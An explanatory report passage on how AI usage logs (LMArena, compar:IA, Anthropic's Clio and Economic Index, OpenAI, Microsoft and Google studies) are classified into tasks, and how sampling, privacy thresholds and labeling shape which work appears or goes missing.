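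LMArena also compared its expert ranking with results on GDPval, the collection of professional assignments. Among the five models in both, the main difference was that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places. This is reassuring for someone choosing between those models, but less helpful for judging how much professional work AI can do, because two tests can rank models in the same order even when the models pass most of one test and fail most of the other.

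The prompts people submit also depend on what the site offers. Singh and colleagues report that Arena capped prompts at 12,000 characters, which kept out long documents. They also found that Chinese prompts rose to 16.4% of the total in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen back to 6.2% by January 2025. After Arena added a separate tab for models with web search, Miroyan and colleagues compared the prompts there with those in the ordinary text section. People used the search tab for current facts and help with decisions, and the text section for problem-solving, programming and creative writing. Arena has since added sections for analyzing documents and for agents, so its early logs are a poor guide to what early visitors might have wanted to do.

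### People who come to test the AI

The French government runs a similar site for French speakers, compar:IA, which opened in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues report in *compar:IA* (2026) that the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of the prompts were in French. They warn that visitors to such sites may write short, simplified prompts to test the models, when in daily life they would be trying to get something done. They also suspect that how the site is presented encourages questions about French language and culture.

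People who run such a site made this judgment without measuring how many visitors were testing. Arena's stock puzzles support it, but they don't show how common testing is, because a person can also test a model with an ordinary request. For example, a lawyer might paste in a contract she has already reviewed to see whether the AI spots the clause she spotted, and her prompt would look the same as one from a lawyer who needs help.

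Termignon and colleagues are more confident about what is missing. Anything typed into compar:IA may end up in a public dataset, so people hesitate to enter confidential or work-related material. The site also removes any conversation in which it detects personal data, about 5% of the total. Law accounts for 3.5% of the topics assigned to prompts and health for 3.2%, compared with 17.7% for science and technology and 14.3% for education. The site is popular in schools, and a national digital-skills program expected to send it more than 1.5 million students during 2026. Privacy and the make-up of the audience are therefore two obvious explanations for the gaps in law and medicine, which are not necessarily a sign that French doctors find AI unhelpful.

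### How profession changes the requests

Arena and compar:IA have no data on their visitors' occupations. Scale, a company that supplies data for training AI, has this information for the contributors who use Showdown, its own comparison service. Contributors get free access to leading models for everyday personal and professional use. Showdown occasionally offers them two answers to compare, and they can decline. Because they come mainly to use the chat, fewer of them should be there to test it. However, contributors who work on AI data are not representative of the workforce.

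Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, used a language model to sort the latest job title on each user's résumé into one of 12 professions. They analyzed 583,043 opening prompts from October 2024 to September 2025. Software engineers used the service to solve problems in 71% of their prompts. Legal and policy professionals relied on it more for writing, which made up 32% of their use.

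Within each subject, the share of prompts written by professionals varied by topic. Healthcare professionals wrote 11% of all health prompts, but 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric and behavioral disorders and under 3% of those about sleep and fatigue. Legal professionals wrote 3.7% of all legal prompts, but 16.6% of those about drafting pleadings, motions and briefs and 1.5% of those about visas and citizenship. Professionals also asked harder questions in their own fields. Gu and colleagues rated 61% of the medical professionals' health prompts and 51% of the legal professionals' law prompts as highly difficult.

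A site that attracts few lawyers will collect legal prompts that include many visa questions and hardly any pleadings. Giving its legal prompts more weight would not solve this, because most of the added weight would go to the visa questions. LMArena faced a related limit when it recalculated its ranking with equal weight for each field. It used only the eight largest fields because the smaller ones had too few votes for a stable result.

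Profession also affects the votes. In 108,176 comparisons, Gu and colleagues could predict people's preferences better when they took profession into account, even after allowing for the topic of the prompt. With that many votes, a statistical test can detect quite small effects, so this result doesn't show how much profession matters. One difference was that software engineers favored the Claude 4.5 models on coding tasks more than other users did.

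### Tests built from Arena's prompts

Developers can train a model on the kinds of requests that Arena's visitors make. Singh and colleagues tested how much this helps on Arena-Hard, a fixed test of 500 difficult English prompts from the site. Instead of a human voter, a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. Arena-Hard ranks existing AI models in almost the same order as Arena's votes do, with a correlation of 98.6%.

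The researchers trained the same small language model three times on the same amount of data, changing only the share that came from Arena contests. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size. The researchers also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
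|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard rose by a relative 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit was specific to tasks like Arena's. Repeated prompts probably explain part of the gain, since 7.3% of the prompts their company received from the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

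In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the experiment didn't involve Chatbot Arena. It used 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes, so LMArena argues that it can't support a claim about gains on the live site. LMArena is right that nobody showed a 112% improvement there. The close match between the two rankings only partly answers this objection, because it comes from models that developers had not trained in this way, and the match might be weaker for a model that had been.

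The evidence against wider gains is also thin, since it comes from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU. A model could become better at writing letters without learning any more of the facts that MMLU tests. The experiment does not separate learning about the tasks from learning the style of answer that a judge prefers. It is good evidence only that a developer with Arena's data can make large gains on a test drawn from Arena without any sign of improvement on a test drawn from elsewhere.

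Some developers have far more of that data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, because their models appeared in so many contests. Most of the public argument over the paper was about a different complaint, that companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. LMArena replied that any company may do this, and that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and disappears as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they work mainly at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The dispute matters for how models rank, but has little bearing on what can be learned about tasks from the log.

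A test built from user prompts has the same gaps as its source. The prompts in Arena-Hard come from people who chose to visit a site for comparing AI, wrote in English, kept within the length limit and didn't mind strangers reading what they typed. Selecting the difficult prompts makes the test harder, but it can't add missing tasks, such as a payroll reconciliation that nobody submitted. The selection also reflects the preferences of whoever wrote the criteria for difficulty. If developers then use the test to guide training, their models improve most on tasks that were already common in the log. Visitors who find that the AI handles these tasks well then have more reason to submit them.

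### What "both are bad" measures

The button for rejecting both answers might reveal unmet needs, since it marks requests that neither model handled acceptably. Chen and colleagues investigated whether its meaning stays the same over time. They used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, so any shift in visitors' verdicts on the same two models must come from the visitors, their prompts or the site.

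For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The ranking of the models held steady, however. When visitors preferred one answer in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January.

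Harder questions don't seem to explain the trend. Adjusting for language, subject, difficulty and length reduced it only to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 points among easy, single-message prompts in English. But the log contained labels and no prompt text, so visitors may have become more demanding in ways the labels missed. Chen and colleagues estimate that the trend would shrink to about one point a month if these unlabeled changes were fairly important, and would disappear only if they mattered far more than everything in the log.

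Voters had become harsher. Among those whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the same voter became more likely to reject both answers, by 1.90 points a month. They identified voters by network address, which can cover more than one person. First votes were also 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later they were cast, which suggests that newcomers had grown used to better AI elsewhere before they arrived.

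Across the whole site, visitors' standards rose as the models improved. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against a typical model from May 2023, yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of contests in August 2024, compared with 19.4% in May 2023. Treating the rejection rate as a measure of unmet needs would therefore miss the models' progress over those fifteen months.

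Chen and colleagues show that a site can correct for the drift by keeping some unchanged models in its contests. They used the monthly change in verdicts on other models to adjust the verdicts on each of 18 fixed models, and the average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Measuring whether AI has improved requires this kind of constant standard, but a study of whether people are satisfied should probably leave the higher standard in, as Chen and colleagues recognize. For example, someone who was happy with a rough summary in 2023 may now want one without errors, and the AI doesn't meet that need even if it is no worse than before.

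Comparing topics within the same month avoids most of the drift. If visitors reject both answers far more often on tax questions than on cover letters, AI may well be weaker at tax. An analyst would still have to check that models of similar strength answered both topics, and that the people asking about tax weren't stricter judges. Puzzles would also have to be removed, because a visitor testing whether models can count the r's in "strawberry" rejects two wrong answers with the same button as a visitor who needed help with a tax return. The votes also don't cover needs that people keep off the site.

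## How private conversations are turned into counts of tasks

Unlike Arena, the large AI companies publish only counts of topics and tasks. Language models produce these counts by reading and sorting private conversations. Employees could not do this by hand, because people send millions of messages a day and some of the content would distress whoever read it.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to turn private conversations into counts of tasks. The Economic Index runs on Clio, and Google's ATLAS uses a similar method. The design of such a system affects which tasks appear in the published counts, and some tasks that people brought to the AI do not appear.

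### One conversation through Clio

Suppose that the payroll clerk finally gives her monthly reconciliation to Claude. She pastes in the hours and payments of 14 bakery employees and asks why the totals differ by $312. After six exchanges she learns that somebody entered one person's overtime twice. She then asks for a short email to the bakery's owner. Clio would process her conversation as follows:

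1. A small Claude model answers questions about the conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. It must answer in at most two sentences and leave out names. It might write: "The task is to find the cause of a discrepancy in payroll records."
2. Another model turns this sentence into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into groups. The analyst chooses how many groups there will be. The algorithm assigns each embedding to the nearest group center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps.
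4. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
5. For each remaining group, a larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from inside the group and 50 from just outside it. It then writes a name and a short description, perhaps "Reconcile payroll and payment records".
6. A Claude model checks the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description contains private information.
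7. Claude proposes broader categories and sorts the groups into them. The payroll group might end up under "Help with bookkeeping", and that category under "Business operations".

Most analysts see only the finished groups. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of groups, because people planning coordinated abuse could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed.

The clerk's email to the owner may have been lost at the first step, when the conversation was summarized. Tamkin and colleagues compared 100 random summaries with the original conversations and judged 93 accurate. The main fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics, so small tasks added to the end of larger ones are likely to be undercounted.

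To test the whole process, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can measure the share of broad topics such as financial planning, but weaker evidence that it can do so for narrow tasks. Conversations written by Claude may also be easier to sort than those of real users.

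The privacy checks also worked well in Anthropic's tests. About 10% of a sample of 5,000 conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. About 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions contained such information. A Claude model made these judgments, and it was right in 98% of 1,237 test cases with known answers.

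### Assigning conversations to O\*NET tasks

Clio builds its groups from the conversations themselves, so they don't correspond to any official list of work. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* instead matched each conversation to an O\*NET task. The 19,530 tasks were too many to give Claude at once, so Anthropic's researchers used Clio's method for building categories to arrange them in a tree, with 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones below them, and the tasks at the bottom.

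Claude first decides whether a conversation might involve an occupational task. If so, it picks the best category at the top of the tree, then the best one within that category, and finally a single task. The clerk's conversation would probably go to business management and finance, then to a category for accounts, and then to a payroll task. If Claude picked the wrong top-level category, it could not reach the right task.

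The researchers checked 150 of these assignments by hand and judged 95.3% acceptable at the top level, 91.3% at the middle level and 86% at the task level. The 150 conversations came from users who had sent feedback to Anthropic, because its privacy policy allows researchers to read those conversations. These users may bring different tasks from other users.

Each conversation counts toward one task, so the clerk's email would go uncounted here too. The researchers also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and found qualitatively similar results. That supports the overall pattern, but a task that people usually bring up alongside a bigger one could still be missing from the count.

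The labels describe the task, regardless of the user's occupation, so a conversation in which someone plans their own meals counts toward dietitians' tasks. About 23% of the conversations that passed the first screen were not for work, and most of these still matched an occupational task. The count for dietitians' tasks can therefore be high even if few dietitians use Claude.

### The designs at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google

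At OpenAI, Chatterji and colleagues classified individual messages. A message such as "make it shorter" means little alone, so the classifier could also read up to ten earlier messages. Classifying whole conversations would have grouped unrelated tasks together, because some people keep one ChatGPT conversation going indefinitely and jump between topics. According to an online summary of the study, *How People Are Using ChatGPT*, the sample was about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. If the clerk had used ChatGPT, her request for an email could have counted as a separate writing task.

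At Microsoft, Tomlinson and colleagues labeled each conversation twice, once for what the user was trying to do and once for what the AI did. When someone asks how to print a document, for example, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, and the AI's action is to train someone to use it. The two sets of labels did not overlap in 40% of conversations. A study that labels only users' goals or only the AI's actions could therefore miss tasks that are in the log.

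Tomlinson and colleagues used O\*NET's 332 intermediate activities instead of its individual tasks, because more than 30 occupations have their own programming tasks and nobody can tell from a conversation whether the user is a data scientist or a web developer. With the shorter list, the classifier could also check every activity against every conversation and keep all that applied. A conversation with two activities counts as half a conversation for each.

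Google's pipeline starts by removing personal details from each interaction. A Gemini model then classifies the interaction as paid work or not. Job hunting and studying don't count as work, nor would planning one's own meals, so Google's work figures exclude some conversations that Anthropic's include. Gemini summarizes each interaction, and a clustering program groups similar summaries. Gemini then summarizes each group and assigns it to an occupation and a task. Iscenko and colleagues ended up with 550,407 groups, covering both work and other uses.

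The table compares the four studies, using the first edition of the Economic Index.

| Study | Sample | Unit of count | Left out | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Index | 1 million Claude.ai conversations, December 2024 | Conversation, with one task each | Business accounts and the API | People judged 86% of task labels acceptable |
| ChatGPT study | About 1.1 million conversations, May 2024 to July 2025 | Message | Accounts provided by employers | Comparison with human labels on WildChat messages |
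| Copilot study | 200,000 US conversations, January to September 2024, half of them with a user's rating | Conversation, divided among its activities | Users outside the US | Comparison with three people who had not seen the AI's labels |
| ATLAS | 14,653,926 interactions, April 6–19, 2026 | Conversation, or single API request | Content of paid API requests, Google Workspace, very short requests | 22.6% of groups matched the exact task in an artificial test |

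Anthropic's 86% and Google's 22.6% come from different tests. Anthropic's reviewers judged whether the chosen task was acceptable, and O\*NET often contains several acceptable tasks for the same request. Google's researchers had Gemini write 16,050 work requests, each based on a random O\*NET task. They ran these through the pipeline and counted a group as correct only if its label matched the most common original task in the group. A question about the tax implications of a contract could belong to a lawyer or an accountant, but only one of those labels would count as correct.

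Google's pipeline was much more accurate for broader categories. It identified the right occupation out of 1,016 for 42.5% of groups, and the right one of 23 major occupational categories for 71.6%. People also find this kind of classification hard. Iscenko and colleagues cite research from 1992 in which workers and their employers disagreed about the worker's broad occupation in 24% of cases and the detailed one in 48%. They acknowledge that their test could be too easy, because Gemini may recognize patterns in text it wrote, or too hard, because the pipeline may sometimes pick a better match than the original task.

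Because of these errors, Iscenko and colleagues prefer to report whether a task occurs instead of how often. This works better for common tasks than for rare ones. A common task will usually appear in the results even if many of its groups are mislabeled, but a single mislabeled group can make it look as if people have brought the AI a rare task that nobody has tried.

### How privacy thresholds remove rare tasks

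A privacy threshold is the minimum number of users or conversations a group must contain before an analysis reports it. The Economic Index drops any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. This protects users and removes some statistical noise, but it makes a rare task look the same as one nobody attempted.

Suppose payroll reconciliation makes up 10 of every million Claude conversations. A random sample of a million would contain about 10 of them on average, and would reach the minimum of 15 only about 8% of the time. If Claude handled 50 million conversations that week, about 500 would be about payroll reconciliation, yet the task would probably be missing from the published list. If the task were twice as common, it would reach the minimum about 90% of the time.

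The number of tasks in the results therefore depends on the size of the sample. In a sample of four million conversations, the rarer task would appear about 40 times on average and almost always reach the minimum. If a company enlarged its sample from one year to the next, more tasks would appear in the results even if nobody changed how they used the AI.

Google drops every group of similar conversations with fewer than 10 users before it assigns the groups to tasks. If 36 people ask about payroll in ways different enough to form four groups of nine, all four groups are dropped, even though 36 users would pass a threshold applied to the whole task. The remaining groups contain about 27 interactions on average, so the cut-off isn't far below the typical size. Iscenko and colleagues drew extra interactions to replace some of those the rule would remove. This restores the size of the sample,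 but rare tasks remain underrepresented.

Google's researchers also cannot analyze any segment of the data, such as one occupation in one country, if it has fewer than 10 users. An occupation could therefore appear in the worldwide figures but be missing from those for most countries. The researchers found 143 languages in the data and call this an underestimate, because the 10-user minimum removes languages with few users.

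Rare tasks can also disappear without falling below a threshold. K-means places every conversation in a group, even if it fits poorly. If only three people ask Claude to reconcile payroll, their conversations may join a large group about spreadsheet errors, and Claude will name the group after what most of them have in common. Tamkin and colleagues warn that the algorithm may handle rare topics badly and that broad labels can hide important subtopics. They also say Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent.

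Anthropic can find some of these tasks in its safety investigations, where a small number of authorized staff use Clio without the minimum group sizes because misuse may involve only a few accounts. The company could in principle count the attempted tasks missing from its published figures in the same way, without naming them.

Analysts sometimes add cut-offs for reasons other than privacy. Tomlinson and colleagues count an activity as present only if it makes up at least 0.05% of activity in the Copilot log. They show that with a 1% cut-off, almost no US workers would have half of their work represented in the log, while with a 0.01% cut-off, almost all of them would. They conclude that usage data is better for comparing occupations than for measuring how much of the work AI is used for.

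### What a formal guarantee would cost

None of these thresholds mathematically guarantees privacy. If a group has 10 users and someone already knows what nine of them asked, the published description may reveal something about the tenth. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from such summaries. It gives 50 conversations as an example of Clio's minimum group size.

The best-known formal guarantee is differential privacy. It limits how much the published results can depend on any one person. For any possible result,

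P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, nobody's data can make any result more than about 10.5% likelier or less likely by a comparable factor.

A company can meet this standard for a simple count by adding random noise. If each person contributes at most one conversation, the usual method adds or subtracts an average of 1/ε, which is 10 when ε is 0.1. An error of 10 hardly matters for a task with 50,000 conversations, but it makes a count of 12 useless. Noise therefore mainly obscures rare tasks, as minimum group sizes do. If one person may contribute up to 20 conversations, the noise must be 20 times as large, or about 200.

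Written descriptions are harder to protect because a company can't add noise to a sentence as it can to a number. Tamkin and colleagues give this as their reason for relying on several imperfect checks and testing them. A company could instead publish only noisy counts for a fixed list of tasks, but it would lose the main advantage of Clio's groups, which can reveal uses nobody thought to list.

### Requests that never reach the classifier

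The companies exclude some requests before any of this sorting begins. The first Economic Index covered only the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. If the clerk's employer had bought Claude for the whole office, her conversation would not have been eligible. Later editions added API traffic that customers send directly to Anthropic. Appel and colleagues report that in November 2025, nearly half of this traffic was computer and mathematical work, compared with about a third of Claude.ai conversations. The mix of tasks in the Economic Index therefore depends partly on which products it includes.

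Iscenko and colleagues did not have the text of paid API requests, or of unpaid ones from the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. They also left out Google Workspace, which includes Google's email, documents and spreadsheets. Many office workers would find it natural to use AI there for tasks such as payroll.

Smaller exclusions can matter too. Google's data doesn't include attached files, and its researchers excluded queries shorter than 10 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If a clerk attached two payroll files and typed "Why don't these match?", the query would probably be left out. The sample also excludes requests that received no response, for example because they broke Google's rules, so it misses some of the AI's most obvious failures to help.

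The way a company draws its sample also affects the counts. For their general picture of Claude's use, Tamkin and colleagues picked conversations at random, so each had the same chance of selection. For their comparison of languages, they picked individual replies and then took the conversations containing them. The second method makes a conversation with 20 replies about 20 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single reply, so tasks that need a lot of discussion look more common.

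### What outsiders can check

Anthropic has published Clio's instructions to Claude, so outsiders can test part of the method on public conversations, even though they can't reread the companies' own. Tamkin and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public dataset. They estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

A test of this kind shows how the classifier performs on WildChat requests, which differ from those on Claude.ai. For instance, many WildChat users wanted instructions for an image generator. OpenAI's check has the same weakness, because its researchers compared the classifiers with human judgment on WildChat messages and then applied them to ChatGPT. If the classifiers make more mistakes on the medical or legal questions that people ask only in private, neither test would reveal it.

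### Daily samples, outputs and agents

Anthropic changed how it collects and labels data for the Economic Index in the June 2026 edition. Earlier editions used seven-day samples. The new system samples some conversations every day, so it can capture tasks that people do only at certain times. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. The share of personal conversations in Claude's chat and office products rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

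A short sample can miss seasonal tasks or exaggerate them. The first edition's main sample came from December 16–23, 2024, when few Americans were preparing tax returns. Google's two-week sample from April 2026 included the US filing deadline, so its figures probably overstate how much people ask about tax during the rest of the year.

Anthropic also began to label each conversation by its main output, using more than 30 categories. About 93% of conversations in the chat and office products produced an output. Explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%. The O\*NET label doesn't record the output, so if one clerk asks Claude to explain how to reconcile a payroll and another has it produce the finished accounts, both conversations would count toward the same task. The new label distinguishes them, but it doesn't record whether the accounts were correct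 or whether the clerk used them.

The growing use of agents makes tasks harder to count, because one session can include several. Anthropic now includes sessions from Claude Code and from Cowork, its agent for office work. It groups Cowork with chat in most of its results and reports some results for Claude Code separately. A clerk could ask Cowork to close the month's accounts, and it might then reconcile the payroll, correct the ledger and write a report to the owner. These might have been three chat conversations with three outputs, but in Cowork they are one session. Anthropic labels only the main output, so it could count the report and miss the reconciliation.

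## Which tasks appear in the logs and which are missing

Once each conversation has an O\*NET label, an analyst can calculate an occupation's task coverage, which is the share of its listed tasks that appear in the log. A task counts as covered if it passes the privacy threshold, so a task with 15 conversations counts as much as one with 60,000.

In the first Economic Index, 36% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks appear in the logs, and about 4% had at least three quarters. In January 2026, Appel and colleagues reported that 49% of occupations had reached a quarter. Some of this rise may come from pooling more data, because the 36% uses only the first edition's data, while the 49% combines data from all editions up to that point.

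### Why pooling samples raises coverage

When analysts pool samples, they count a task as covered if it passed the threshold in any of them. Adding a sample therefore can't lower the pooled figure, even if people have stopped giving AI systems some of the tasks.

Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, so five must be covered to reach a quarter. Four are common and appear in every sample. Another four are as rare as the payroll reconciliation in the earlier example, which had an 8.35% chance of reaching the minimum of 15 in a sample of a million conversations. Nobody brings the other 12 to the AI system. The chance that at least one of the rare tasks reaches the minimum is 1 − 0.9165⁴, or 29%, in a single sample and 1 − 0.9165¹⁶, or 75%, with four pooled samples. If every occupation were like this one, pooling would raise the share of occupations reaching a quarter from 29% to 75% without any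 change in what people do.

Labeling errors accumulate in the same way, because a task that passes the threshold once by mistake stays in the pool. To find out how much use has spread, one would compare single samples of the same size, with the same threshold and labeling model. Anthropic switched to a newer Claude model for labeling between its September 2025 and January 2026 reports, though it had earlier found that such changes tend to have modest effects.

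In its March report, Anthropic (2026) added a sample from February 2026. The pooled figure stayed at about 49%, and almost all the tasks in the new sample had appeared before. Pooling samples pushes coverage up even when use has not spread, so a level figure is better evidence of little change than a rising figure is of wider use. Anthropic had released a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.5, between the November and February samples, but few new kinds of task had appeared in the log by February.

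The choice of which rare tasks to count can also change an economic forecast. Appel and colleagues estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth, counting only tasks with at least 200 conversations in a sample of a million. They chose that cut-off because it reproduced their result from an earlier, smaller sample. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have raised the estimate to about 5 points.

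### A few tasks account for much of the use

Coverage doesn't show how unevenly people use AI across the covered tasks. Anthropic tracks this unevenness by the share of use that falls under the ten most common tasks. Its later reports date the first edition's data to January 2025.

| Sample | Top ten tasks on Claude.ai | Top ten tasks in the API |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 21% | – |
| August 2025 | 23% | 28% |
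| November 2025 | 24% | 32% |
| February 2026 | 19% | 33% |

The November sample of Claude.ai conversations included more than 3,000 different work tasks. The most common, modifying software to correct errors, made up 6% of those conversations and one in ten API requests. In the earlier data that Miller and Tang used, 500 tasks accounted for just under 80% of all use.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the drop from 24% to 19%. Programmers were moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which sends its requests through the API and splits a job into small calls with different labels. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Of these reasons, only the move to Claude Code may reflect a change in what Claude can do.

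Coverage also gives every task in an occupation equal weight, even though some take up far more of the working day. Only two of data entry workers' nine tasks appear in Claude's logs, but one of them, reading and entering data from source documents, takes up most of their time. Half of microbiologists' tasks appear, but the hands-on laboratory work that takes up most of their time does not.

Only a small share of radiologists' tasks appear in the logs, but these include the two that take the most time, interpreting images and writing reports. Since O\*NET labels describe the request and not the user's job, some of these conversations may come from patients asking about their own scans.

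### Google's broad but shallow coverage

Google's data covers a wide range of occupations but usually only a small share of each one's tasks. Iscenko and colleagues found Gemini use in 68% of occupations, which together employ 88.4% of US civilian workers. Among occupations with any covered tasks, the median share of tasks covered was 21%.

The 88% includes everyone in the United States whose occupation is one from which at least 50 Gemini users worldwide have brought tasks. The figure could therefore be 88% even if very few of those workers used AI.

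Iscenko and colleagues counted a task only if it had at least 25 users, and about a fifth of all O\*NET tasks met this threshold. No task met it in 29% of occupations. At least a quarter of tasks did in 30% of occupations, at least half in 11% and at least three quarters in 3%. The 30% figure is lower than either of Anthropic's, but Iscenko and colleagues warn that differences in sampling and their stricter privacy rules make the comparison unreliable. Only about 14% of conversations in the Gemini app and AI Mode concerned work, so Google's sample of work is much smaller than its total of 14.7 million interactions.

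The occupations with no covered tasks tend to be physical. Nearly a third of heavily physical occupations, including fast food cooks and refuse collectors, show no AI use. Manual tasks make up 28% of the O\*NET list but only about 5% of work interactions. Tasks that require analysis and judgment rather than fixed rules make up 35% of the list and 65% of the interactions.

When a manual task appears in the log, the AI has usually not performed it. Google's sample contains more than ten thousand conversations in which people asked about car mechanics' tasks, such as testing vehicle parts, rewiring systems or inspecting components for wear. For manual work, people overwhelmingly wanted information. If enough mechanics ask which wire to check, rewiring counts as covered, even though the AI has only answered questions about it.

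Some gaps probably arise because the list of occupations separates jobs that involve the same requests. Short-term substitute teachers, for example, are one of the largest occupations missing from Google's data. A substitute's request for a worksheet on fractions is the same as a permanent teacher's, so a classifier could easily assign it to another teaching job.

In the June 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic reported that managers made up 23% of the Claude users who answered its survey, while management tasks accounted for 4% of sessions. Managers may be more likely than others to answer surveys, so 23% could overstate their share of users. Even so, a shortage of managers is unlikely to explain why so few sessions involve management tasks. Managers may use Claude mainly for writing and analysis, which O\*NET often lists under other occupations, and do the managing themselves.

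### Tasks that people find hard

Iscenko and colleagues compared what Americans ask Gemini about with how they spend their time, leaving out sleep and paid work. The data on time came from a national survey in which people keep a diary of one day. Government services and civic obligations made up a share of conversations almost 20 times their share of time. The ratio was more than seven for professional and personal care services, which include legal, medical and financial help, and almost six for education. Eating and drinking made up a share of time about 18 times their share of conversations.

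Requests about benefits claims and court papers, where a wrong answer can be expensive, are more common than one would expect if people chose tasks only by how much they trust an AI with them. This fits the idea that people seek help with what they find hard to do alone. Nearly half of the medical, legal, financial and government conversations took place outside office hours, when there may be nobody else to ask.

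The twentyfold figure does not measure difficulty directly, because few people spend much of an average day on government business and even a modest number of questions produces a large ratio. The tax deadline in Google's sample may have raised the ratio further. Difficulty and trust can also go together, since someone baffled by a form may be confident that the AI understands it.

Within one kind of work, the mix of requests can be much closer to the mix of activities. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and an estimated 27.6% of their working time. The scientists Anthropic surveyed rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analyzing data.

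### Observed and theoretical exposure

Comparisons with employment or time show which tasks are scarce in the logs. To find tasks that AI could do but that people don't bring, researchers also need a judgment of what AI can do. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic compared the company's logs with ratings that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had published in 2023. Each O\*NET task had received a score:

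- 1 if a language model alone could make the task at least twice as fast
- 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so
- 0 otherwise

An occupation's theoretical exposure is the average of its tasks' scores. For observed exposure, Massenkoff and McCrory counted a task only if it scored above zero and had enough work-related use in Claude's logs. They gave full weight to tasks that users had fully automated and half weight to tasks that users did together with Claude. They then weighted each task by its share of the job's time.

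Computer and mathematical occupations had a theoretical exposure of 94% and an observed exposure of 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%. Observed exposure was 67% for data entry keyers, and theoretical exposure was 90% for office and administrative work overall. Observed exposure was zero for 30% of US workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders.

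Part of each gap arises because tasks people do alongside Claude get half weight. If programmers used Claude for every task but always worked alongside it, their observed exposure would be 50%. The 61-point gap for computer and mathematical work therefore does not mean 61% of the tasks are missing from the logs.

Theoretical exposure is also imperfect, because it relies on people's and models' judgments of task descriptions. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that these judgments may reflect what language models could do in early 2023. AI has improved a lot since then, so many scores of 0 or 0.5 are probably too low. Tasks with a score of 0 already account for 3% of Claude's use.

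The other 97% of use falls on tasks that the raters considered feasible. This is weaker support for the ratings than it seems, because users and raters may share the same beliefs about what AI is good at. If both wrongly thought AI couldn't do a task, the task would have a low score and no conversations, so the two measures would agree.

Observed exposure also depends on who uses Claude. Across the 22 major occupation groups, the ratio between a group's share of Claude conversations and its share of jobs varies by a factor of 72. Massenkoff and McCrory found that the US government's forecast of an occupation's job growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower for every 10-point increase in observed exposure. Theoretical exposure alone showed no such link. When Yin and Ogut applied their reweighting to observed exposure, the link shrank by 45%.

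### Explaining one missing task

A gap between theoretical and observed exposure could mean that the AI cannot do a task after all, that something blocks its use, or that nobody has tried. Any of these could explain an example from Massenkoff and McCrory. The task "Authorize drug refills and provide prescription information to pharmacies" has a theoretical exposure score of 1, yet they had never observed Claude doing it. They thought the score was right because a language model could in theory speed the task up.

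An investigator should first check that the task is really missing from the logs. A few clinics may have tried it without reaching the privacy threshold, or the classifier may have assigned their conversations to a similar task done by pharmacists. Anthropic could check for both possibilities without publishing anything about the clinics.

If the task is missing, the evidence in the table would help explain why. The test would use past refill requests together with the patients' records. The AI would decide whether to approve each request, and pharmacists would check its decisions alongside those of clinic staff, without knowing which were the AI's.

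| Evidence | AI cannot do it | Something blocks its use | Nobody has tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on several hundred past requests | More serious errors than staff make | No more errors than staff make | No more errors than staff make |
| Clinics that allow AI and connect it to patients' records | Staff try it and give up | Staff use it regularly | Staff rarely use it |
| A demonstration at some of those clinics, chosen at random | Use rises, then falls back | Little change, since staff already use it | Use rises and stays up |

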